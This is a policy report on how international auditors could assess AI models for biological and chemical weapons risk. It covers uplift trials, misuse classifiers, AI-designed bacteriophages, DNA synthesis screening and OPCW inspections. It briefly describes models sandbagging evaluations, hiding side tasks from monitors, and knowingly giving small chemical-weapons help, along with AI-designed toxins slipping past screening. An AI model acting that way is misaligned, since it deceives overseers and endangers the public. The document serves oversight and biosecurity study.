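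This result is in tension with the verdict on CB-2. If biologists from other fields can nearly match specialists by using the model, then it has already replaced some scarce expertise. But five teams working on one problem are not enough evidence to settle the question. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but every team had access to it, so there was no comparison group to test that belief.

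Anthropic used a comparison group when it tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. In a trial with 33 participants, PhD-level biologists with AI scored 0.64 on planning tasks, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, although none of the plans was fully workable. These plans were only on paper, and the benefit seems to be smaller in real laboratories. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less with experiments.

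### From a test score to a verdict

An audit would need thresholds for deciding which scores are worrying. Anthropic's include the average expert's score on the virology questions, 0.80 on the agent tasks, and the 75th percentile of human participants on the RNA challenge. These are reasonable choices, but nobody has shown that the danger increases at those scores.

It would be better to connect uplift to the chance of an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift. This is informed guesswork, and the same research found that experts and forecasters had expected 27 percent of people with AI to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual rate. But governments would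 need an estimate of this kind to set a threshold, and they could at least argue about its assumptions.

An auditor who reports only whether a model has crossed a strict threshold can also miss a change that matters. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model without its protections could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, which was modestly more capable. It still restricted access to some dual-use biology on both models.

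Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. A model may fail because it lacks an ability or because the testers did not know how to elicit it. In the LabBench tests, agents often chose the wrong experiment, but one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Anthropic found that better prompts and software tools reduced some of Mythos 5.1's weaknesses, though the model still came up with few new ideas. An attacker may have months to discover what works, while an auditor may have two weeks. A low score should therefore count as evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the testers were skilled and tried hard, and the audit should report how much time, money and computing power they used.

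A model may also recognise that it is being tested and become more cautious, or deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic monitored how its own staff used Mythos 5.1 and found no sandbagging. But the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what it wrote in its visible reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, so its failure to find sandbagging is only mildly reassuring. An auditor could compare the model's answers in tests with those in ordinary use, examine its internal activity, or briefly retrain a copy on similar harmless tasks to see whether its score jumps.

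High scores can overstate the danger, as Righetti had argued. Models had beaten most virologists on written questions before the Active Site trial began, but in the trial they did not clearly improve participants' laboratory work. A high score is enough reason to require strong protections for a model, but an audit meant to tell governments how likely an attack is needs trials with people.

### Protections, weights and training data

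If a model is rated CB-1, safety depends on keeping its knowledge from people who would misuse it. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. It also vets customers who get exemptions, pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and investigates suspicious accounts.

An auditor can test the filters by trying to defeat them, and should do this in every product that gives people access to the model. Mythos 5.1 gave bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It did better on Anthropic's own website, where the company adds safety instructions, but a business that builds its own product on the model might leave those instructions out. Tests should also cover agents that operate a computer. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) says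 Anthropic reported in February 2026 that, in some of these settings, two of its models had knowingly given small amounts of help towards making chemical weapons.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information from 2025 models. Filters have become much stricter since then. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card for those models, the blogger thezvi complains that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sends users to a weaker model. An audit should count these false alarms too. Otherwise a company could get a perfect result by blocking all of biology, and researchers would move to models with weaker protections.

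Anthropic also lists security against theft of the weights among its protections, but no company can publish the details without helping thieves. An auditor would have to check the access records and read reports from hired hackers who tried to break in. The helpful-only version deserves particular attention because testers need it, but it is the most dangerous copy to lose, since a thief would not have to remove any refusals.

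Anthropic says it filtered the training data for Mythos 5.1 but does not specify whether any of the filtering removed dangerous biology. An auditor would want to read the filtering records and search the remaining data for anything the filters missed. Capability tests also provide a rough check. Whatever Anthropic removed, the model still knew enough virology to score more than twice as high as the average expert. Specialised biology models often have no filters on requests, so their training data may be one of the few things an auditor can usefully check.

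### Research that Anthropic could not classify

A company should be able to use monitoring to identify who is trying to misuse its models. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), shows how hard this is in biology. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents, and did not accuse anyone of intending harm.

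All five cases involved apparently professional research. In one, a user had Claude draft an entire grant application about a group of dangerous viruses in about an hour. The proposed research would have been as useful for weakening a virus as for preserving its harmful features. In another, a researcher working on toxins for a national programme asked Claude to keep the descriptions of some agents vague in official progress reports, which might be a sign of a weapons project or just ordinary secrecy about unpublished work.

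Even a complete record of a researcher's conversations with a chatbot might not show what the work is for. Anthropic points out that most of the scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research, because their superiors had not told them its real purpose. If researchers do not know the purpose of their work, an auditor will not find it in their messages.

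Anthropic could act without deciding whether the research was a problem, because the researchers had broken its rules by using Claude from places where the company does not offer it. In the two toxin cases, it banned the accounts for that reason. An international auditor could not rely on that rule. If the same research came from a university in Boston, both the auditor and Anthropic would have to judge the research itself.

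Anthropic's filters blocked much of the most dangerous work on viruses but let most of the toxin research through. Anthropic says this was by design, because it built the filters to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, and the toxin research concerned new compounds that might become medicines. An auditor would pass the filters if the test was whether they did what the company intended, but not if it was whether Claude could assist a state programme.

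Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of countries it considers adversaries and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Because the search was limited to those countries, the figure does not cover similar research in the United States or Europe. An international audit could hardly be so selective, because China would have good reason to refuse one that treated a Chinese virologist as a suspect but not an American doing the same experiment.

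Ambiguous findings can also turn into accusations once they become public. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* began by describing "several potential plots", although the company had said it could not tell whether the research was legitimate. A government receiving such findings from a foreign auditor might also assume the worst.

Anthropic concludes that filters alone cannot separate good uses from bad ones and that companies should offer their models' most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users. Vetting would give an auditor something easier to check, such as whether the company verified a customer's identity and institution, but it would not help much if the institution itself were the problem. One of the five cases involved dozens of researchers, some connected to military institutes, who reached Claude through a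 platform that hid their location. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned within days and later sent other companies' models the questions that Claude had refused, which an audit of one company would have missed.

### What an international auditor would need to see

An auditor with only the public version of a model would learn something about its filters and very little else. The other tests require access that companies normally give only to their own staff and a few chosen partners.

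| Subject of the audit | Access needed | What a refusal would leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets and agent tasks | Private use of the final model and the helpful-only version, with software tools and ample compute | Whether a low score reflects ignorance, refusal or poor elicitation |
| Red-teaming | The same, for cleared specialists over several weeks, with full transcripts | How far a capable expert could get |
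| Uplift trials | Several months with the model, or the raw records of the company's own trials | Whether the model's knowledge is useful to real people |
| Misuse protections | Every product that uses the model, plus reports of past failures | Whether an untested route has weaker filters |
| Security of the weights | Access lists, logs and the results of attempted break-ins | Whether someone could take the model and remove its protections |
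| Training data | Exclusion rules and a way to search the data | Whether the filtering removed what the company said it did |
| Monitoring | Flagged conversations and investigation files, with users' names hidden where possible | Whether the company notices misuse and acts on it |

Auditors could not do some of this even with the company's full cooperation. Anthropic has agreed to keep no record of some business customers' conversations, and the platform that served the virologists used one of these agreements to conceal their questions. An audit treaty would have to require companies to keep some records. Anthropic already requires customers to accept 30 days of storage before they can use Fable.

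Uplift trials would be the hardest to fit into an audit. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, but the results came out the following February, after companies had released better models. Governments are unlikely to make a company wait that long before every release. Auditors could instead organise a large trial every year or so and use cheaper tests in between to judge whether a new model is different enough to need another large trial.

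The tests also need protection. If a company sees the questions beforehand, it can train the model on them, or train it to fail them. Dyno's unpublished sequences are a good example of how to prevent this. An auditor's questions can also reveal what its government knows about weapons, especially if they concern nuclear weapons, where many of the right answers are state secrets. The transcripts would be sensitive for the same reason, so the auditors might have to leave them with the company under seal.

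If a company refused to allow any testing, outsiders could still review its evidence. METR (2026) did this for the part of an Anthropic risk report that covers automated AI research, and had no complaints about how the company presented the available evidence. A reviewer can find gaps in an argument this way, but would have trouble noticing if the company had run a test and left it out.

Letting auditors test the public model but not the helpful-only version would be the partial refusal most likely to mislead other governments. Auditors could test the public model for months without getting dangerous help and still not know whether it lacked the knowledge or its safeguards were blocking it. The difference hardly matters to ordinary customers, but it would matter a great deal if someone stole the weights and could remove the safeguards.

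## Design tools and downloadable models beyond the reach of a laboratory visit

Everything an auditor would ask Anthropic for, from the helpful-only model to the files on suspicious accounts, depends on a company that holds the weights and records how people use them. Much of the AI in biology and chemistry has no such company behind it. A university group or small firm trains a specialised model, often puts the weights online, and moves on to another project. Once the weights are public, the developer no longer controls the model that inspectors would come to examine.

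### A drug-discovery model turned towards poisons

The best-known warning came from a 2021 security conference organised by Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, normally used AI to propose new medicines and avoid toxic molecules. As a thought experiment, they asked what would happen if the software favoured toxicity instead, and then tried it. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of research on cancer drugs, recounts that the software proposed tens of thousands of molecules in under six hours. Some were known chemical warfare agents, and the software predicted that some of the new ones would be even more toxic.

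The researchers made none of the molecules and withheld the operational details. The work appeared in a journal in March 2022, and King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called it a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to discover drugs. Filippa Lentzos, one of the researchers, works at the college.

The experiment showed that the software was easy to redirect, but nobody tested whether the new molecules were poisonous, and a chemist might have been unable to make some of them. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the fear of AI-invented chemical weapons unreasonable and pointed out that the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. That is a good reason to doubt that a poisoner would bother with a new molecule, but a government might want an agent that other countries' inspectors do not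 monitor.

In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, quoted by Hasnain, the researchers described their company as "one very small company in a universe of many hundreds" using such software. An inspectorate set up to monitor a few frontier developers in the United States and China would have had no reason to visit a company that small.

### Viruses that infect bacteria

The second experiment prompted James Lewis to write about AI and biological weapons. A team led by Brian Hie, of Stanford University and the non-profit Arc Institute, used two AI models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The models produce DNA sequences much as a chatbot produces text. Samuel King, a graduate student, ran the project. He and Hie started from ΦX174, a well-studied virus that infects *E. coli* and has a genome of only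 about 5,400 letters.

The team posted its results in September 2025 on bioRxiv, a site for papers that other scientists have not yet reviewed, according to Science News Explores' *AI can now write working genetic instruction books from scratch*. Many news reports still treated the viruses as new when the journal *Science* published the paper in August 2026. Pappas, in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*, called the *Science* paper "already old". The main changes by then were that the work had passed peer review and that *Science* printed a commentary with it, by Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University.

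Schneier's *AI Is Learning to Write Genetic Code* (2026) quotes a news report that the models generated about 700,000 designs. The researchers narrowed these down to nearly 300 and synthesised and assembled 285, of which 16 (5.6 percent) produced working viruses, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026). Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026) overstates the result a little by describing the 16 as exceptionally good at killing *E. coli*, since they were simply the designs that worked. But some did outcompete the natural virus, and a mixture of them killed bacteria that had become resistant to it. Hie hopes that such mixtures could replace failing antibiotics.

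How new the viruses were is debatable. Pappas reports that they are more than 90 percent similar to known ones. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026), by a blogger with an academic background in bacteriophages, compares the model to one that has studied many copies of a famous poem and, given the first line, writes something very like the rest. On this view, the model mostly reproduced a virus from its training data.

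This is a fair correction to the headlines, but a 10 percent difference in a genome of this length is about 540 letters, and the researchers point out that a single mutation can disable even the simplest genome. Making that many changes and still getting a working virus takes more than copying, although the model could have borrowed many of them from related viruses. Either way, the experiment is a long way from producing a human pathogen. The study does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus, as Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* points out.

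### How design tools differ from chatbots

Biological design tools can take much less computation to train than frontier chatbots. Many useful tools are far smaller than the largest version of Evo 2, which is at the high end with 40 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, which by the usual rule of thumb takes roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 2 percent of the 10²⁶ threshold that President Biden's executive order set for AI models in general, but about twenty times the order's separate 10²³ threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Evo 2 would also exceed the main limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

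Academics often make these tools. The Arc Institute, the US National Science Foundation, two scholarship funds and a Stanford institute funded the bacteriophage work. The users are mostly scientists too, because the tools are hard for anyone else to use. Evo 2 returns strings of DNA letters without explanation or laboratory advice, and King had to build a separate system to decide which designs were worth making. A novice would get much less from Evo 2 than from a chatbot, but could use the two together. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University who works on biosecurity, told Pappas that future AI agents might coach non-experts through biological design.

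Design tools are also harder to test than chatbots. An evaluator can compare a chatbot's answer with an expert's, but the only sure way to find out whether a generated genome works is to make it. Hie says that synthesising DNA is still expensive. Testing a dangerous virus this way would also create what the audit was supposed to prevent. Auditors would therefore have to use harmless substitutes, such as bacteriophages, and estimate how far the results apply to dangerous viruses.

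Checking a model's training data may not show an auditor what the model can design. Hie's group left out viruses that infect people, animals or plants, but Allison Berke of RAND told Pappas that nobody knows how training data translate into abilities. A model might need data on a particular family of viruses before it could design one, or it might learn enough from viral genomes in general. If the second is true, an auditor would learn little from a list of excluded viruses.

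### Auditing a university group

An audit of a group like Hie's would be smaller than an audit of Anthropic. Auditors could read the paper and the code before the visit. On site, they would ask for unpublished material: records of what the group removed from the training data, any earlier versions of the model, the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and the discussion about whether to release the weights. They would find few customer accounts to check and perhaps no record of outside users' requests, because people run the model on their own computers.

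An auditor would most need to know whether someone else could restore what the group had left out. In *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, Kovac reports that Inglesby and Hanke call the exclusion commendable but say that further training on pathogen data could partly undo it. They add that nobody knows how easy this would be or how much ability it would restore. An auditor could find out by retraining a copy, but that copy might be the most dangerous biology model in existence, and a university computer room would be an unsafe place to keep it.

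Bloomfield and colleagues suggest instead restricting access to the data most likely to teach a model how to make viruses more harmful, using tiers similar to those that confine the most dangerous pathogens to high-security laboratories. Auditors could then check whether a group had permission to hold the data it trained on, which is much easier than judging what the model can do. Inglesby and Hanke go further, writing that using such data to generate genomes of viruses that infect people, animals or plants "should not be pursued". *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre, quotes them.

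An international inspectorate could not visit every biology department and drug company that trains a model. Research funders may be better placed, because they can require an independent check, as a condition of a grant, before the group releases anything. Such checks would still miss privately funded work.

Hie defends releasing Evo 2 openly, arguing that natural pathogens are a greater risk than AI designs because they are easier to obtain and produce, and because nobody can build safety checks into evolution. Open tools also speed up research, including work on defences against biological attacks. The comparison with natural pathogens is probably right for now, but it gets weaker as the tools improve, and publishing the weights is permanent. The argument about safety checks is even weaker for an open model, since users can remove the checks.

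### After the weights are public

Inspectors can make a company fix a filter or withdraw a model from its own servers, but they can do neither once other people have copies. Researchers have already adapted Hie's open model for other tasks, as Pappas notes, and they did not need permission. Users can modify a downloaded chatbot in the same way so that it stops refusing requests.

How much this limits audits depends on how far downloadable (open-weight) models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

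Other measurements show a longer gap. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found open ones four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train their models towards tests they have seen. None of these figures is specific to biology, and two models that match overall could differ in how much virology they know.

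Kimi reached a level of general ability similar to that of Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of the model whose weapons tests Anthropic described in September. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 64 days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1. If auditors had started an eight-week laboratory trial on the day of that release, they would have had eight days to write up the results before Kimi became free to download.

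An audit of a closed model's protections may remain true of the company, but after three or four months governments can no longer learn much from it about what the public can do. Someone whom Claude refuses, or whom Anthropic declines to vet, can try a downloadable model instead.

The finding about capability lasts longer and may become more useful. If auditors learn that a closed model gives novices real help with weapons, governments can expect a downloadable model to do the same within months and use that time to prepare. Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score in private well before they release anything, so an auditor with access during development would give earlier warning.

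Auditors have to examine an open-weight model before its weights are released. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). That left outsiders twelve days to test the model while Moonshot could still decide to withhold the weights, which is enough time for question sets and some red-teaming but not for a trial with people. Auditors would also need the weights themselves, under seal, to test what the model could do with its protections removed. This deadline could disappear for China's most capable models if the country goes ahead with requiring them to stay closed.

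### Checking the DNA order

A genome on a computer cannot infect anyone unless someone makes it physically. Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist suppliers, and many suppliers voluntarily compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Inglesby and Hanke want the law to require this screening.

The United States moved some way towards that on 5 November 2026, when the White House issued a new policy. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more letters, verify its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and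 Technology (NIST) will write the screening standards and try to get dangerous orders past the screeners. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, the buyers a terrorist would presumably imitate. Suppliers that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and they can undercut those that do. Large American suppliers have therefore endorsed a law covering the whole market.

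Two bipartisan bills are before Congress, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants their sponsors to merge them into one law that covers every supplier, reseller and maker of synthesis machines selling to American or foreign customers. The Commerce Department would write binding rules within a year, and NIST would test screening software against AI-designed sequences. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to introduce the combined version in the next one.

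An American law would not bind a Chinese supplier selling to a Chinese laboratory, and China has a large synthesis industry. GenScript, one of the world's biggest suppliers, has major production sites in Nanjing and many US customers. Such a company would have a strong commercial reason to follow US rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that access to the American market could spread screening worldwide without a treaty, and describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. But the larger the share of suppliers that sell only within China, the less this can achieve, and Beijing would have to pass its own law to cover them. A joint statement by American and Chinese specialists in February 2026 called for mandatory screening, so the idea has at least some support among Chinese specialists.

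### Whether screening does more than audits

For designs that have to be made as DNA, the case for screening DNA orders over auditing laboratories is strong. A supplier doesn't need to know whether a sequence came from Evo 2, a chatbot, a retrained copy of either or a textbook, so screening works just as well after a model's weights are public. An order for part of a dangerous virus is also much better evidence of a customer's purpose than a question about virology. Screening also wouldn't require AI companies to show their code to a rival government.

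Compliance is also easier to verify. An inspector can place test orders with a supplier and count how many get through, without having to decide how much uplift is too much. If governments had to choose between inspecting university groups and DNA suppliers, inspecting the suppliers would probably be the better use of time.

Screeners can still miss designs, especially those that do not closely resemble anything on their lists. In 2025 Microsoft found that AI-generated versions of toxic proteins had got past suppliers' checks. Software patches reduced the problem, according to Pappas, but someone had to find it first. Audits of design tools could give screeners early warning of what new models can produce.

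Screening DNA orders also doesn't stop chatbots from giving advice. A chatbot can help someone who has ordered nothing suspicious by explaining why an experiment failed, and some biological weapons need no synthetic DNA. Only the chatbot's own protections can prevent it from giving this help, so auditors would still need to test them.

A laboratory can avoid suppliers by making DNA itself on a benchtop synthesiser. To address this, the new US policy requires machines bought with federal money to run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. That should stop a student or a careless researcher, but it would not stop a state weapons programme, which could build its own machine.

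Sequence screening does not cover chemical weapons. None of the molecules in the drug-discovery experiment contained DNA, so a sequence screener would not have seen them. Making one would require ordinary chemicals, many of which industry uses by the tonne. The closest equivalent to screening is tracking the most worrying of those chemicals and inspecting the plants that handle them, which the OPCW has done since 1997.

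## How chemical plants are inspected under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The OPCW's inspectors visit private factories that make pesticides, plastics and medicines, usually without suspecting them of anything. Like these factories, AI companies are private, have trade secrets and make products with both peaceful and hostile uses, so the inspections are a natural model for auditing them. The chemical inspection system has also been running for almost thirty years, whereas governments failed to agree on a similar one for biological weapons.

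### Which plants the OPCW can visit

Every year, each member government collects figures from its chemical companies and declares them to the OPCW. A company's reporting requirements depend on the chemicals it handles. Schedule 1 lists chemicals that have almost no use except as weapons, such as the nerve agent VX. Schedule 2 chemicals have limited commercial uses. Industry needs Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk, but armies have used some of them as weapons. Phosgene, for example, was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

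Many chemical plants make none of the chemicals on the treaty's schedules, but some could switch to making toxic ones. The treaty therefore also covers "other chemical production facilities", which make ordinary carbon-based chemicals. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires a government to declare any site that made more than 200 tonnes of these chemicals in the previous year, unless it made only explosives or hydrocarbons. The declaration gives the site's owner, address and main activities, but gives its output only as one of three broad ranges. Any member country can ask to see this information, so companies have reason to prefer a range to an exact figure.

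The rules on notice and duration below come from the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for businesses that expect an inspection. The inspection numbers come from OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

| Type of site | Which sites inspectors can visit | Minimum notice | Time limit | Inspections in 2025 |
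|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any declared facility | 24 hours before arrival in the country | None | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Those handling more than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 48 hours before arrival at the site | 96 hours | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Those making more than 200 tonnes | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 24 hours | 10 |
| Other production facilities | Those making more than 200 tonnes | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 24 hours | 130 |

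OPCW software helps choose which sites to inspect, based on how risky a plant looks from its declaration and when inspectors last went there. For the other production facilities, the choice is partly random and must also spread visits fairly across the world. Schedule 2 sites in Britain have been inspected every three or four years on average.

The treaty limits how many inspections a country must accept each year. For Schedule 3 sites and other production facilities combined, the maximum is three plus 5 percent of the number of such sites the country has declared, or 20 if that is lower. A country reaches the limit of 20 at 340 sites. In a country with 1,000, inspectors could visit at most 2 percent of them in a year.

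The OPCW has 193 member states and, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, about 100 inspectors. They carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. Before the pandemic they carried out 241 a year, according to India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025). The budget decision, OPCW (2025), allows for 210 inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. It budgets €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification, and calls on 32 members to pay what they owe. In March 2026 the Director-General warned that rising travel costs and worsening security might prevent inspectors from completing the year's plan.

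### Managed access and confidentiality

OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* includes rules on managed access in its verification annex, which let the host limit what inspectors see. The host may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to checking whether scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products are present. If a site has many sensitive buildings, the host can ask inspectors to pick a certain number to enter. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

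In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered or closed off is unrelated to a violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The drafters wrote these rules for challenge inspections, but governments can also use them during routine visits to other production facilities.

A separate annex protects the information inspectors collect. A government can designate the information it provides as confidential, and OPCW staff may see it only if their work requires it. Staff sign secrecy agreements that remain in force for five years after they leave. Inspectors must work in the least intrusive way that is still effective, and their reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance. If a staff member leaks confidential information, the Director-General can punish them and, in serious cases,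 waive their immunity from prosecution. A special commission handles confidentiality disputes between the OPCW and a member state. But the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company that loses a valuable secret may struggle to get compensation.

Secrecy agreements also don't stop hackers. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the OPCW blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails and stopped an advanced malware campaign that could have exposed confidential information. An inspectorate that held the secrets of leading AI companies would probably attract even more determined attacks.

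### Inspecting a factory with a secret catalyst

Suppose a British company makes 600 tonnes a year of a flame retardant that contains phosphorus, using a catalyst that its competitors would like to copy. Britain has declared the site, and the OPCW selects it for inspection as one of the "other chemical production facilities".

British officials phone the company at least 120 hours before the inspectors are due at the site. The staff use the five days to take the catalyst's recipe out of the control room and cover the drums that hold it. Two to four inspectors then land at a British airport, where government officials and a technical adviser from the Porton Down defence laboratory meet them. The officials check the inspectors' passports, equipment and written mandate. The mandate requires the inspectors to check the declaration and make sure the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals.

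The inspectors must reach the factory within 12 hours of landing. A manager briefs them for up to three hours on what the site makes, how it is laid out and which parts are commercially sensitive. The company provides a room the inspectors can lock and seal to protect their equipment and notes. After a tour, both sides agree on an inspection plan.

The inspectors follow the process from the raw materials to the warehouse and consider whether the equipment is suitable for making a flame retardant. A pipe leads to a closed building, where the company prepares the catalyst. This building is outside the declared plant, so the inspectors have to negotiate access. The company lets one of them look in from the doorway. The inspector can't tell what is in the covered drums inside, so the team asks for a sample of the building's waste. The company agrees on condition that the analysis shows only whether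 chemicals on the Convention's schedules are present, and the analysis finds none.

The inspectors also want to check the 600 tonnes against the production records. For this type of plant, they can see records only if both sides agree that it would help. The company shows them monthly totals with the catalyst column covered.

The inspectors have up to 24 hours after the visit to write up their preliminary findings, which they review with the British officials and the company. The final report, with any comments from the British government, goes to the Director-General within 30 days of the inspection. It describes the closed building and what the company offered instead of full access, and it remains confidential.

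The inspectors have learned a fair amount about the plant but almost nothing about the catalyst. They can say that they found no sign of a Schedule 1 chemical and that the plant matched its declaration, but they cannot be sure what it made six months earlier. A dishonest company would have had five days to clean up, though traces of chemicals are hard to remove completely. The inspectors only need to know whether certain molecules are present, which they can find out without learning how the company makes its product.

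### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

Any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. Wasil and colleagues note that the accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a request only if three quarters of its 41 members, or 31, vote to do so within 12 hours.

The treaty requires only 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. The host can then dispute the boundaries of the site and has up to 108 hours from their arrival to let them in, so access can come as late as five days after notice. While the dispute continues, inspectors who have reached the site can watch the exits and check departing vehicles. Once inside, OPCW inspectors have up to 84 hours and can work around the clock, but the host can still use managed access. The MIRI draft treaty is much stricter on access time, since it would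 require the host to open an AI site within 24 hours.

No member has requested a real challenge inspection since the treaty came into force in 1997, though Britain and others have held practice exercises. Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame the accused states' powerful protectors, but there are other likely reasons. If the inspectors found nothing, the accuser would look foolish and the accused would seem innocent, even if it had moved the evidence during those five days. The accuser might also have to reveal how it knew about the site, or face a request to inspect one of its own sites.

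Governments can also take less confrontational steps, such as asking each other for explanations through the Executive Council, as they have done over reports of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war. In March 2026 the Director-General told the Council that he had received no sufficiently substantiated request to do more, and that his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative.

Challenge inspections may still deter some cheating, although nobody can measure how much. An AI treaty that depended on them could easily end up with no inspections, because the United States and China would be the most important countries to inspect and few governments would want to accuse either of them.

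### What Syria left out

Syria joined the convention in 2013 under American and Russian pressure. According to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*, a sarin attack by President Bashar al-Assad's military had just killed more than 1,400 people outside Damascus. The government declared its chemical weapons, and an international operation removed and destroyed them.

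Syria's declaration was false. By October 2024 Syria had amended it 20 times, and the OPCW still had 26 unresolved issues, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. These included serious questions about possible undeclared weapons and large quantities of chemical agents. The inspectors could tell that the government's account was inconsistent, but they could not find what was missing.

Meanwhile, the OPCW's members had set up a team in 2018 to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights in the Organisation* (Abdulghany, 2026) reports that in April 2020 the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Al-Lataminah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it was hiding. Syria did not do so,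 and in April 2021 the members took away its right to vote and hold office. They had never punished a member this way before, according to Newsday. The punishment was mild, since Syria could still attend meetings, and it did not make Assad's government reveal anything.

After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, Syria's new government opened suspected sites and handed over tens of thousands of pages of documents. In May 2026 inspectors found a cache of undeclared chemical munitions, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack, according to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Russia's delegate to the Security Council responded that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself". Governments may still dismiss findings they dislike, although an independent inspectorate can make this harder.

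Syria amended its declaration again in June 2026, and the Executive Council restored its rights in July, although 19 of the 26 issues were still open. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026) reports that these were the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under OPCW verification since 2014. A first missile followed in November, according to Syria's state news agency (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

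Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. In August 2025, experts from Assad's weapons programme told the OPCW about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The area was too dangerous to visit until January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the cylinders had left the base on 24 December and had reportedly ended up in a scrapyard, where inspectors later found parts that might have come from them.

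More than 100 sites may have been involved in Syria's old chemical weapons programme. Abdulghany puts the extra cost of the Syrian work in 2027 at about €12.3 million, more than a third of the OPCW's verification budget for that year.

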